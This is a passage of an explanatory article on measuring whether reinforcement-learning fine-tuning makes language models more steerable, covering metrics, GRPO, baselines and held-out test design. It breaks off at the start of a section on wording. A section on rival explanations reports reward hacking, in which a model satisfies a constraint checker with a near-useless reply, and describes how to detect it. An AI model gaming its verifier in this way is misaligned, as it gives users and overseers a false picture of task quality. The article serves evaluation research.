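# Measuring controllability gains from reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

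## What is measured, and what a claimed gain must rule out

Steerability, sometimes called controllability, is how closely a language model's outputs match the range of specific goals users may set, such as a given length, tone, reading level or format. Developers can try to raise it by fine-tuning the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards outputs for meeting the request. They usually report success as a higher score on a test. Whether the higher score means the model is more steerable depends on what the test measures and what the developers compare the trained model with.

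Take one request: make this text harder to read, but no more formal. A program can check both halves. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, work with rewriting requests of this kind, and they measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which approximates a US school grade:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

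They measure formality with the Heylighen-Dewaele score, which depends only on parts of speech. To compute it, they add up the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtract the percentages of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, add 100, and halve the result.

Suppose the source text has 200 words in 20 sentences, with 260 syllables, which puts it at grade 3.65. One rewrite joins the sentences in pairs with semicolons and changes no words. The sentences are now 20 words long and the grade is just over 7.5, but formality is unchanged because every word is still the same part of speech. This rewrite succeeds, though it is inelegant. Another rewrite keeps the 20 sentences and swaps short words for long ones until the 200 words have 326 syllables, which also gives a grade just over 7.5. But long words in English are often nouns ("we got there late" might become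 "the delayed arrival"), and if 20 of the 200 words change from pronouns and verbs into nouns, the formality score rises by 10 points. That is about a third of the span that covers the middle 95% of the texts Chang and colleagues collected. The user did not ask for this side effect, and in this case expressly ruled it out, but a test based only on reading grade would score both rewrites the same.

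A rewrite can also fail by changing the text half as much as the user wanted, or twice as much. The model can return the source unchanged, which avoids every side effect but makes none of the requested change. It can also produce an unrelated passage that is very hard to read, so Chang and colleagues use a second model and a human reviewer to screen out unrelated rewrites before they compute any score.

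### How RL fine-tuning changes a model

The run starts from a model that can already answer requests, and this exact checkpoint is called the pre-RL model. The model receives a prompt and samples several outputs, which differ because generation involves chance. A verifier, which is a program or model, scores whether each output meets the request, and this score is the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Many rounds of this produce the post-RL model. The procedure needs a way to score outputs, but it doesn't need correct answers for the model to copy.

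In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check rather than a model of human preferences. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) write a short Python function for each constraint (a checkable demand, such as using a certain word at least three times) and add up the rewards when a prompt contains several. Chang and colleagues instead use a graded reward, which increases as the output gets closer to the requested reading level and formality.

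A common algorithm for the weight update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics and which judges each output against the others sampled for the same prompt. If output $i$ receives reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If the model samples eight rewrites and two pass a pass/fail check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the update reinforces each pass more strongly than it discourages each failure. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. At any one step, then, the algorithm can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, which is important when assessing what the training added.

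Many runs also include a penalty that may keep the model close to its starting point. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the pre-RL model. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength. DeepSeekMath uses 0.04, Chang and colleagues use 0.01, and Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, use 0.001. Pyatkin and colleagues set it to zero in some runs, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty. The setups differ enough that these numbers are not strictly comparable, but the coefficient still matters when judging a claimed gain, because a weak penalty leaves little to protect the qualities of the text that the verifier ignores.

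### Steerability, quality and familiar instructions

A model can write very well and still be hard to steer. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, make the distinction exact. Let $r$ be a function that scores any output by how well it serves one user's goal. Let $r^*_X$ be the best score that any conceivable output could get, $r^*_{S}$ the best score among the outputs the model is able to produce, and $r(h)$ the score of what the user in fact obtains. The shortfall then splits in two:

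$$r^*_X - r(h) = \underbrace{(r^*_X - r^*_{S})}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r^*_{S} - r(h))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The producibility gap is large when the model cannot write the wanted text at all, and the steerability gap is large when it can but the user's prompt doesn't get it to. Tests of general quality mostly measure producibility. Vafa and colleagues also note that the steerability gap is trivial to close on its own, since a model that can produce only one text always produces its best text. This is a hazard for RL, which tends to be judged by a single number. A run that narrows the model's range could look like progress if the test covered only the narrower range.

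Chang and colleagues define steerability more broadly, as the distance between the request and the output, whichever gap causes it. They generate prompts from a fixed template, so differences in users' skill don't affect the measurement. The broader sense suits a before-and-after comparison better, because a developer who wants text that is harder to read but informal cares first whether the model produces it, and only then about the cause of any failure.

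A model that follows a few familiar kinds of instruction is also not necessarily steerable. IFEval, a widely used benchmark of checkable instructions, has 25 constraint templates. Pyatkin and colleagues note that developers commonly build synthetic training data for instruction following, in at least one case from IFEval's own list. A model could learn each template separately without becoming steerable more generally. To address this, they built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 constraints outside that list.

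Familiarity applies to combinations of instructions as well as to single ones. Chang and colleagues observe that people often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but seldom for text that is more formal and shorter. A test drawn from chat logs will contain many requests of the first kind and few of the second, so a model that always increased formality and length together would do well on it. The request for harder but no more formal text is useful because it requires the model to increase difficulty without formality, when the two tend to increase together.

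### The gain as a difference

The claim that RL made a model more steerable is a claim about a difference between two models. Take $n$ held-out requests, that is, requests kept out of training and out of every choice made during development, including the choice of which checkpoint to report. Let $s(M, x)$ be the average score of model $M$'s sampled outputs on request $x$, with higher meaning better. The gain is

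$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,s(M_{\text{post}}, x_i) - s(M_{\text{pre}}, x_i)\,\big]$$

If the measure is an error, the subtraction is reversed. Both models answer the same requests, so neither can score better by getting easier ones. $M_{\text{pre}}$ has to be the checkpoint from which the RL run began. A published score for a model with a similar name is not a valid substitute. A score from an earlier stage of the same model isn't either, because the gain would then include the effect of any training between that stage and the RL run.

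$G$ also depends on the mix of requests. If RL raises the score by 0.10 on common requests and lowers it by 0.30 on rare ones, a test with 90% common requests shows a gain of 0.06, while a test of the same two models split evenly between common and rare requests shows a loss of 0.10. Both figures are correct, but only the even split is very informative about the full range of goals users may set. Even a sound $G$ measures the effect of the whole training run, including its prompts. To attribute the gain to one ingredient, such as the reward, the developers need a control arm, which is a comparison model trained in the same way except for that ingredient.

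### Rival explanations of a higher score

Suppose $G$ comes out positive. Five other things could have produced it.

The post-RL model may have been trained on the test items or close copies of them. Measuring $G$ again on fresh requests, with new source texts and new kinds of constraint, separates this from a real gain. The post-RL model should keep most of its lead on these requests if it has become more steerable, but not if it was merely trained on the test. The subtraction in $G$ partly corrects for test items in the pretraining data, which both checkpoints saw, but not for test items among the RL prompts, which only the post-RL model saw.

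The developers may have run the baseline badly, for example by giving the pre-RL model an unfamiliar prompt format, a tighter length limit or fewer attempts. Rerunning both checkpoints with identical prompts, sampling settings, number of attempts and scoring code would fix this. Tu and colleagues make matched conditions a minimum standard for any RLVR claim, and argue that without them nobody can tell how much of a gap comes from extra search. Their evidence comes from mathematics, code and question answering, but the same reasoning applies to rewriting. Rewriting may be even more sensitive to mismatched conditions, because a stray opening such as "Sure, here is your text" changes the word count and can fail a format check for reasons unrelated to steering.

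The pre-RL model might have produced the same outputs through ordinary sampling. The right test compares the post-RL model with best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the pre-RL model and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. If best-of-N matches the post-RL model at a modest N, the training has made good outputs more frequent without making new ones possible. That is still useful, because a user who gets one reply per request is better off when the first reply is right, and pays for one output instead of N. But it casts doubt on the stronger claim that the model can now satisfy requests it could not satisfy before.

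The training may have taught the model to satisfy the verifier rather than the user, which is called reward hacking. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes the verifier in instruction following as a proxy for doing the task, and warns that the link between the two breaks under strong optimisation. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a model had to answer a question and include exactly five numbers. It replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which gets full credit from a constraint checker but is close to useless. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, describe the same weakness in logic puzzles, where a verifier that checks only whether each example gets the right label cannot distinguish a general rule from a list of the labels.

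To detect reward hacking, developers have to score the same outputs again with a measure not used in training, such as a human or model judge's rating of how well the reply answers the underlying request. If the verifier's score rises and the independent score holds steady or rises too, the gain is probably real. If the independent score falls, some or all of the gain is probably not real. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats rising verifier reward with falling correctness as the sign of reward hacking. A held-out test set scored by the same verifier can show a large false gain even if none of its items appeared in training, because a trick that fools the verifier on training requests will usually fool it on new ones.

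Finally, $G$ may be noise. Outputs vary between samples, a test of a few hundred requests covers only a small fraction of those users could make, and a second RL run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. $G$ should therefore be compared with the differences that appear when nothing of interest has changed, such as those between two scorings of the same checkpoint with different sampling seeds. Tu and colleagues ask for at least three seeds, reported with their spread. However, repeated sampling from one trained model shows only how stable that model's score is. The only direct way to find out whether the training recipe would produce the gain again is to repeat the training.

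## Choosing a measure of steerability

The gain $G$ is only as informative as the score used to compute it. For a request like "make this harder to read, but no more formal", developers have three broad options. They can check whether each output passes or fails, measure one attribute, or measure several attributes together and compute how far the output is from the request.

### Pass rates and single scores

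Pass/fail scoring works well for demands with no middle ground, such as using a certain word three times. The result is also easy to interpret, since a pass rate of 70% means seven in ten replies met the demand.

Pass rate works less well for attributes that come in degrees. Suppose a user wants at most 100 words, and the pre-RL model writes 400 while the post-RL model writes 101. Both fail, so the pass rate shows no gain, although most users would much prefer the 101 words. If a different run cuts the output from 101 words to 99, the pass rate jumps from 0% to 100% for a change that nobody would notice. Developers can allow some tolerance around the limit, but the measured gain then depends partly on the tolerance they choose, so they should choose it before looking at any outputs.

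Measuring the attribute itself solves this problem, because the score reflects the drop in excess from 300 words to one in the first run. It still misses side effects, as with the two rewrites in the earlier reading-grade example. Ranking two outputs against each other, as preference-based training does, also loses information, because the post-RL model could win every comparison with the pre-RL model and still be far from what users asked for.

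### Distance in goal space

Chang and colleagues place the source text, the request and the output in a goal space, which has one axis per measurable attribute. If $\mathbf z_0$ is the source, $\mathbf z^*$ the request and $\hat{\mathbf z}$ the output, the steering error is the straight-line distance between request and output:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert \mathbf z^* - \hat{\mathbf z}\rVert_2$$

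The steering error rises if the model changes the right attribute by the wrong amount, and it also rises if the model changes an attribute it should have left alone. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues split the error $\mathbf e = \mathbf z^* - \hat{\mathbf z}$ into a part $\mathbf e_{\parallel}$ that lies along the requested change and a part $\mathbf e_{\perp}$ at right angles to it. They then divide each part by a different length:

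$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf e_{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert \mathbf z^* - \mathbf z_0\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf e_{\perp}\rVert}{\lVert \hat{\mathbf z} - \mathbf z_0\rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures the error along the requested direction relative to the size of the requested change. Orthogonality measures movement perpendicular to that direction relative to the model's total movement. Zero is best for both.

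For example, in a goal space with axes for reading difficulty and formality, a source text might be at (0.4, 0.5). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the target is (0.7, 0.5). The model's rewrite lands at (0.6, 0.7). The error is (0.1, −0.2), and its length is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.04} = 0.224$. The rewrite fell 0.1 short of the requested 0.3 increase in difficulty, so miscalibration is 0.33. It also moved 0.2 perpendicular to the requested direction, out of a total movement of $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04} = 0.283$, so orthogonality is 0.71.

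If the model instead returns the source unchanged, the steering error is 0.3, the full distance from source to target, and miscalibration is 1, because none of the requested change happened. There are no side effects. The orthogonality formula divides zero by zero in this case, but Chang and colleagues count copying as a trivial way to minimise orthogonality, so it is natural to set orthogonality to 0.

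The table adds three more possible rewrites of the same source. The pass/fail column uses an invented rule that reading difficulty must be within 0.15 of the target.

| Rewrite | Position | Pass/fail | Error in difficulty alone | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat harder, too formal | (0.6, 0.7) | Pass | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Copy of the source | (0.4, 0.5) | Fail | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
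| Right difficulty, too formal | (0.7, 0.7) | Pass | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Slightly harder, same formality | (0.5, 0.5) | Fail | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Far too hard, too formal | (1.0, 0.7) | Fail | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The rewrite with the right difficulty and the one that is only slightly harder have the same steering error, 0.20, for opposite reasons. Miscalibration and orthogonality distinguish them. But miscalibration ignores sign, so the copy and the rewrite that is far too hard both score 1.00, though the copy changed nothing and the rewrite made twice the change the user wanted. Developers need the sign to tell whether RL fixed undershooting or caused overshooting.

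Orthogonality is the easiest of these numbers to misread. Formality rises by the same 0.2 in all three rewrites that are too formal, yet their orthogonality ranges from 0.71 down to 0.32, and the rewrite with the largest steering error has the lowest value. Moving further in the requested direction makes the same side effect count for less, even when the output has already passed the target. A copy of the source also gets a perfect score, and the pre-RL model of Chang and colleagues copied the source in 13.2% of its test prompts. Papers should therefore always report orthogonality with steering error and miscalibration, and the undivided sideways distance (0.2 here) is worth reporting too.

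The split is also useful on real models. When Chang and colleagues compared models in a goal space with four axes, the median miscalibration of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 models fell from 0.667 at 8 billion parameters to 0.455 at 70 billion. Steering error barely improved with size across the Llama models, and orthogonality stayed high, at 0.718 for the best of them. Larger models had become better at judging how much to change, which anyone looking only at steering error would have missed, but not much better at leaving other attributes alone.

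Baselines also help readers recognize a bad score. Choosing a random level on every axis gave a median error of 0.770, compared with 0.452 for the largest Llama model. A copying baseline would be a good addition, because it would show whether a model does better than leaving the text unchanged. It is trivial to compute, since its error on any request is the size of the requested change.

### From raw attributes to a common scale

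Distances only make sense if the axes have comparable units. Chang and colleagues collected 8,303 texts from news articles, novels, Reddit posts and television recaps, measured four attributes of each, and stretched the middle 95% of the values onto a scale from 0 to 1. If $\tilde z$ is the raw value and $q_{0.025}$ and $q_{0.975}$ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of texts, then

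$$z = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tilde z - q_{0.025}}{q_{0.975} - q_{0.025}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" means that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The measure of lexical diversity counts how many words a text runs, on average, before its proportion of distinct words drops below a threshold.

| Attribute | Raw value at 0 | Raw value at 1 | Agreement with a model judge |
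|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (Flesch-Kincaid grade) | 2.8 | 12.9 | 73.2% |
| Formality (Heylighen-Dewaele score) | 40.4 | 69.1 | 73.3% |
| Lexical diversity | 44.8 | 128.5 | 67.0% |
| Length (words) | 78 | 1,509 | 84.1% |

In the worked example, the source is at about grade 6.8 on this scale, and the user wanted grade 9.9. The rewrite reached grade 8.9, and its formality score rose by almost 6 points.

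The scaling makes a difference of one school grade count about as much in the final score as 3 points of formality or 143 words. Nobody knows whether users would agree with that weighting. Clipping also removes any penalty for going past the ends of a scale. For example, texts at grade 13 and grade 20 are both scaled to 1, so a model asked for very difficult text can overshoot by seven grades without lowering its score.

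Users don't give coordinates, so the requests have to be put into words. Chang and colleagues use a template that says "slightly" for changes smaller than 0.2, "much" for changes larger than 0.5, and no modifier for changes in between. The request "make this harder to read" therefore doesn't specify whether the target is 0.25 or 0.45 above the source. To avoid penalizing the model for this ambiguity, they sort both the requested and the actual change into the same bins before computing the scores they report. A model that moves the text by 0.25 when the requested change was 0.3 gets full credit.

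Binning is fair to the model, but it makes the score sensitive to small changes near the bin boundaries. If RL moves a typical change from 0.19 to 0.21, the output changes bin, while a move from 0.21 to 0.45 leaves it in the same one. Publishing the unbinned figures alongside the binned ones would show whether a gain depends on the binning.

The bins also give words meanings that users may not share. For example, the template uses "make it longer", with no modifier, for an increase of 0.2 to 0.5, which on the length axis is roughly 290 to 720 extra words. Most people who asked for a longer version of a 100-word paragraph would be surprised to get back 400 words or more. A pre-RL model that adds 50 words has arguably understood the request, but it scores badly. A model trained on the same template can learn what the words mean on this scale, which will lower its miscalibration.

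Chang and colleagues used only reading difficulty and formality in their RL run, so the length problem doesn't affect it. But in any run that trains and tests with one template, part of the gain may come from learning how much change "slightly" and "much" stand for in that template. One way to check is to test both checkpoints on requests that state the amount outright, such as "raise the reading level by three grades". If the post-RL model keeps its lead there, it has learned more than what those words mean in the template.

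### Why goals are sampled evenly

A test set also needs a rule for choosing requests. For each source text, Chang and colleagues pick three of the four attributes at random, draw a change of between 0.1 and 0.7 up or down for each, and leave the fourth unchanged. They limit the draw near the ends of the scale so that they never request that a very informal text become much more informal. Their main test has 64 source texts with 32 requests each, or 2,048 requests in total.

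Drawing goals this way gives rare combinations, such as "more formal but shorter", as much weight as common ones. This matters because the rare ones are harder. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had a steering error of 0.404 when a request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

Chang and colleagues evened out the source texts too. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the positions of real texts in goal space from randomly scattered positions, then used its output to give more weight to texts from sparsely filled regions. Without this reweighting, the scores were similar and if anything slightly worse. The comparison varied only the source texts, so it doesn't show that sampling is unimportant in general. The gap between 0.404 and 0.535 suggests that the choice of requests matters a good deal more.

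Sampling requests evenly measures coverage, but a company deciding whether to ship a model may care more about the requests its customers actually make. Developers can measure both with one evenly sampled test by reporting the results for each type of request and then computing a second average weighted by real usage. Measuring coverage with a test drawn from usage logs is harder, since the test may contain too few rare requests to measure how well the model handles them.

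### Checking the attribute measures

Everything so far assumes that the formulas track what people mean by "harder to read" or "more formal". To check this, Chang and colleagues showed a model judge each source text with its rewrite, in random order, and asked which version was harder to read, more diverse in its language, more verbose and more formal. They then compared the judge's choices with the direction of change according to the formulas. Agreement ranged from 67.0% for lexical diversity to 84.1% for length, where guessing would give about 50%. (They derived these percentages from Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, as $(\tau+1)/2$.)

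With around 2,000 pairs, even 67% agreement is far above what chance would produce, so the formulas and the judge are responding to something in common. But the agreement rate alone doesn't show how accurate the formulas are. Agreement would be about 67% if the formula and the judge each picked the right version 79% of the time and made their mistakes independently, or if one were perfect and the other were right only 67% of the time. The length result shows that disagreement doesn't have to come from the formula. Counting words is hardly open to error, so the 16% disagreement must come from the judge, or from the fact that "more verbose" doesn't quite mean "longer".

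Agreement could also be inflated because Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters judged its own rewrites. If the model treats formality in an unusual way, the same bias may affect both its writing and its judgments. A judge from another model family would reduce this risk, and human readers would be better still.

The judge only said which version was more formal, so the check provides no evidence that a change of 0.4 on the formality axis feels about twice as large as a change of 0.2. Steering error and miscalibration both rely on something like this being true. Asking readers to rate the amount of change on a scale from "slightly" to "much" would test it directly.

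The most serious gap for a before-and-after comparison is that a formula validated on the pre-RL model's rewrites may not be valid for the post-RL model's rewrites. RL may make a rare trick common, such as joining sentences with semicolons to raise the reading grade. Developers should repeat the validation on outputs from both checkpoints. If agreement drops sharply after training, part of the measured gain probably reflects a weakness in the formula.

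Rule-based formulas can still be a reasonable choice despite these doubts. Chang and colleagues chose them because they give the same result every time and anyone can trace how a score was calculated, whereas with a learned scorer it can be hard to tell the scorer's errors from the model's. Their framework also allows validated learned scorers, which may be the only option for attributes like warmth or politeness.

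### Shift, range, specificity and real users

Other researchers have measured steerability without using a target point. Some of their measures would be misleading when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but others capture aspects of steerability that distance in goal space misses.

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, ask how far a prompt can shift a model from its usual behaviour. They work with personas, for example agreeableness or openness. They first put yes/no questions to the model without any steering ("Is the following statement something you would say?") and turn its answers into a probability distribution, the base profile $p$. Then they add $k$ statements of principle to the prompt, ask again and get a steered profile $p_k$. If $\hat p^+$ and $\hat p^-$ are the profiles of a model that always answers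 in the positive or negative direction, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, the index for positive steering is

$$\gamma_k^+ = \frac{W(p, \hat p^+) - W(p_k, \hat p^+)}{W(\hat p^+, \hat p^-)}$$

The index runs from −1 to 1, and it is negative when the prompt shifts the model opposite to the intended direction. Plotting it against $k$ shows how much prompting a given shift takes. Most of the six models tested were easier to steer in the negative direction than in the positive.

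Correcting for each model's starting point makes sense when comparing unrelated models, but it can mislead when comparing the same model before and after RL. For example, suppose each profile is reduced to the probability of an agreeable answer, with the extremes at 0 and 1. If the pre-RL model is at 0.5 unprompted and 0.9 when asked to be agreeable, its index is 0.4. If the post-RL model is at 0.8 unprompted and 0.95 when asked, it gets closer to what the user wanted, but its index drops to 0.15 because it had less room to move. Steering error avoids this problem because it measures distance to a fixed target and both checkpoints start from the same source text. The persona index also handles one dimension at a time, so it can't register side effects. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no answers may only approximate how a model behaves in free text.

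RL may also narrow the range of texts a model will write. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows two relevant ideas from control theory. The reachable set contains every attribute value that some allowed input can produce from a given starting state, such as the opening of a conversation. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from all starting states or, in a relaxed version, from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of them.

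They estimate both by sampling. Divide the attribute into $N$ bins and draw $m$ independent outputs. A bin that the model hits with probability at least $p$ escapes all $m$ draws with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any such bin is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

and Cheng and colleagues also require $m \ge N$. With 10 bins and $p = \delta = 0.05$, that comes to 104 samples. If a bin is still empty after 104 samples, one can say with 95% confidence that the model reaches it less than 5% of the time with these inputs.

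The controllable set costs much more. It takes $k$ starting states, with

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the total weight of bins that the estimate wrongly includes. The overall confidence is $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$, where $\delta_R$ is the error allowance for each reachable set. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, $k$ is 57. Raising 0.95 to the 57th power leaves almost no confidence, so $\delta_R$ has to be far smaller. At 0.001, each starting state needs 180 samples, and about 10,000 dialogues buy just under 90% confidence for a single attribute.

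Coverage, the share of the attribute's range that lies inside the controllable set, does not measure how closely a model's outputs match the requests. Cheng and colleagues asked models for stories at a given formality between 0 and 1 and gave feedback over five turns. When the first prompt included five examples, two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. A model that wrote at a random level of formality, whatever the request, would also cover the whole range eventually, but its outputs would miss the request by a third of the scale on average. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, given one turn and no examples, was not much better, missing by about a quarter.

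Coverage is therefore a poor main measure of an RL gain, but a useful secondary one. If steering error falls while coverage shrinks, the model has probably become more accurate over a smaller range of outputs. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the chosen inputs, attribute measure and starting states, so these must be the same for both checkpoints. Fine-grained estimates over several attributes could also require a very large number of samples. Ten bins for each of four attributes make 10,000 combinations, and in the worst case each starting state would need at least that many samples.

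Requests also differ in how specific they are. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark with three levels of specificity. The top level specifies what to express, for instance more redundancy. The middle level specifies how to express it, for instance by immediately paraphrasing each point. The lowest level fixes the wording, for instance by requiring the text to contain "(i.e.,". A model judge scores each reply from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the rest of the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 2.0, where an ordinary average would give 3.0.

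Xu and colleagues report that control often degrades at the finer levels, but the sharp drop occurred with activation steering, which alters a model's internal numbers while it generates text. On Gemma 2, one such method fell from 2.76 at the top level to 0.07 at the lowest, while prompting stayed around 3.0 throughout. One exception for prompting was Llama 3.1, which scored only 2.10 on the lowest-level language requests when prompted without examples, but 3.15 with three examples.

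For RL, the levels are most useful for varying the test. Training rewards usually come from demands at the lowest level, because a program can check those, and a gain there may not extend to a looser request for the same quality. The combined score is less useful because it could rise when fluency improves even if steering doesn't. Xu and colleagues also caution that model judges may give too much or too little credit for fine-grained compliance. At the lowest level, a plain text search could replace the judge.

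None of these methods involves a person trying to get what they want from a model. Vafa and colleagues, whose distinction between producibility and steerability appeared earlier, test this by sampling an output from a model, showing it to a user and asking the user to make the same model produce it again. The model has already produced the target once, so any shortfall is due to steering. Their main study covered ten image generators, with 554 target images and 277 participants. Other people rated 60% of the attempted reproductions unsatisfactory. After five tries, the last image was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if retrying made no difference. A smaller study on language models gave similar results.

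They also rewrote users' first prompts automatically, without reference to the target image, and got more than half the improvement that users did. Some of the apparent steering therefore comes just from having several attempts.

The reproduction task would need adapting for a before-and-after comparison. If each checkpoint has to reproduce its own outputs, the two face different targets, and a post-RL model with a narrower range gets easier ones. Vafa and colleagues found this effect in image models, where artificially restricting the models improved steering but worsened producibility. Developers could instead pool targets from both checkpoints and test each checkpoint on the whole pool. One model might be unable to produce some of the targets, so the test would again mix producibility with steerability, but both checkpoints would face the same targets.

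### What to use before and after RL

For attributes that come in degrees, steering error is the best main measure of an RL gain. Its target stays fixed while the model changes, it penalises both copying and side effects, and it gives credit for partial progress. Developers should always report miscalibration and orthogonality alongside it. For exact demands, such as a required word or a valid file format, a pass rate is simpler and loses no information, while a 0–1 scale would only add false precision. If developers suspect that training has narrowed the model's range, they should add a coverage estimate. If they intend to claim that users will find the model easier to steer, they need to test it with users.

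Whichever measure they pick, developers should fix the attributes, scaling limits, bins and mix of requests before training starts. They should set the limits using a separate collection of texts, as Chang and colleagues did. If they rescaled the axes to fit each checkpoint's outputs, the same rewrite would have different coordinates before and after training, and the subtraction in $G$ would be meaningless.

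## Building a held-out test set

With the measure fixed, $G$ depends on which requests the developers keep out of training. A "new" request can mean a new source text, a new phrasing or a kind of demand that training never touched, and a model can improve on one of these without improving on the others. The safest order of work is:

1. Write down the claim, for example "the model now keeps to length limits it never trained on", and work out from it what has to be new in the test.
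2. Divide the raw material (source texts, constraint types or both) into a training pool, a development pool and a test pool.
3. Generate requests separately within each pool.
4. Make every choice using the development pool, then run both checkpoints on the test pool once.

### Why the split comes before the requests

A rewriting request joins a source text to a goal, so many requests share one text. Chang and colleagues trained on 384 source texts and tested on 64 others, with 16 goals per text. (They count 3,072 training requests, which is only eight per text, so one of these figures is probably a slip.)

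Suppose they had instead generated 16 requests for each of the 448 texts and randomly moved one in seven requests into the test set. For a typical test request, the training data would contain about 13 other requests about the same text. More than 90% of the texts would appear in both the training data and the test set, so the test would consist almost entirely of new requests about texts already used in training.

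Some of the test requests wouldn't be new either. Each request in the RL run was for a change to one of two attributes, in one of two directions and one of three sizes, so there are only 12 different prompts per text. Among 16 requests for one text, at least four must repeat an earlier prompt word for word, and a random split would put copies of many of these prompts in both the training and test sets.

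The post-RL model could then do well by remembering what worked for a particular text, such as joining its sentences in pairs, without getting better at judging how much to change an unfamiliar one.

Requests built from related material should all go on the same side of the split between training and test data. Two chapters of one novel have the same narrator and much the same vocabulary, so the whole novel belongs on one side. News stories about one event should also stay together. Even then, test items can leak into training by other routes.

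### The development set

Developers make dozens of choices during an RL run, including the reward weights, the length of training and the checkpoint to release. If they use test scores to make these choices, the final score will be too high. For example, if 20 checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 60% and each is tested on 300 requests, the best will score about 65% by luck, assuming their errors are independent. Checkpoints from one run tend to fail on the same requests, so the real bias would be smaller, but it is always upward. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves a guarantee for a new distribution of prompts that holds only if the choice of model is independent of the test set.

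The development set should differ from the training data in the same way as the final test. If the test uses unseen constraint types but the development set uses the training types, developers will tend to pick the checkpoint that has specialised most in the training types. They need separate lists of constraint types for training, development and testing.

Pyatkin and colleagues used IFEval and IFBench to compare training recipes, such as how many constraints to put in each prompt. Selecting recipes this way may have slightly inflated their final IFBench score. A team that trains on their training constraints could use IFEval for development and keep IFBench for the final test.

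### A ladder of novelty

The table lists the possible tests roughly from least to most new. The examples assume that the model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40, among other demands.

| What is new | Example of a test request | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompt or source text | "At most 30 sentences", attached to an unseen question | The model meets trained demands on other content |
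| Wording | "Don't go over 30 sentences" | It responds to the demand and not just to one phrasing |
| Parameter value | "At most 8 sentences" | It can apply the demand to amounts that training never rewarded |
| Combination | A sentence limit together with a required keyword, after training on each alone | It can meet familiar demands jointly |
| Constraint type | Two statements for every question | It has learned something about checkable demands in general |
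| Constraint category | Any length demand, after training with none | The gain extends to a kind of skill that no training reward covered |

The order isn't strict, since twelve familiar constraints at once may well be harder than a single unfamiliar one. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) treats the number of combined constraints, from 1 to 12, as a separate axis from unseen constraint types.

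It is best to test several levels of generalization and change one thing at a time. If a test combines new texts, new wording and new constraint types, a gain is impressive, but the absence of a gain is hard to interpret. The model may have learned nothing transferable, or it may only have failed to handle the new wording.

A test on the lowest rung is sometimes the right choice. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes training on 56,339 prompts with constraints from IFEval's 25 types, then testing on IFEval. The overlap was deliberate, because the experiment was about learned rewards and needed the same rule-based checks in training and testing. But a gain measured this way supports only the claim in the table's first row.

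#### Wording and arrangement

Few experiments test new wording directly. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Pyatkin and colleagues changed where the constraint appears. In the single-turn form, the user states the task and the constraint together. In the multi-turn form, the user asks the model to rewrite its earlier answer to meet the constraint.

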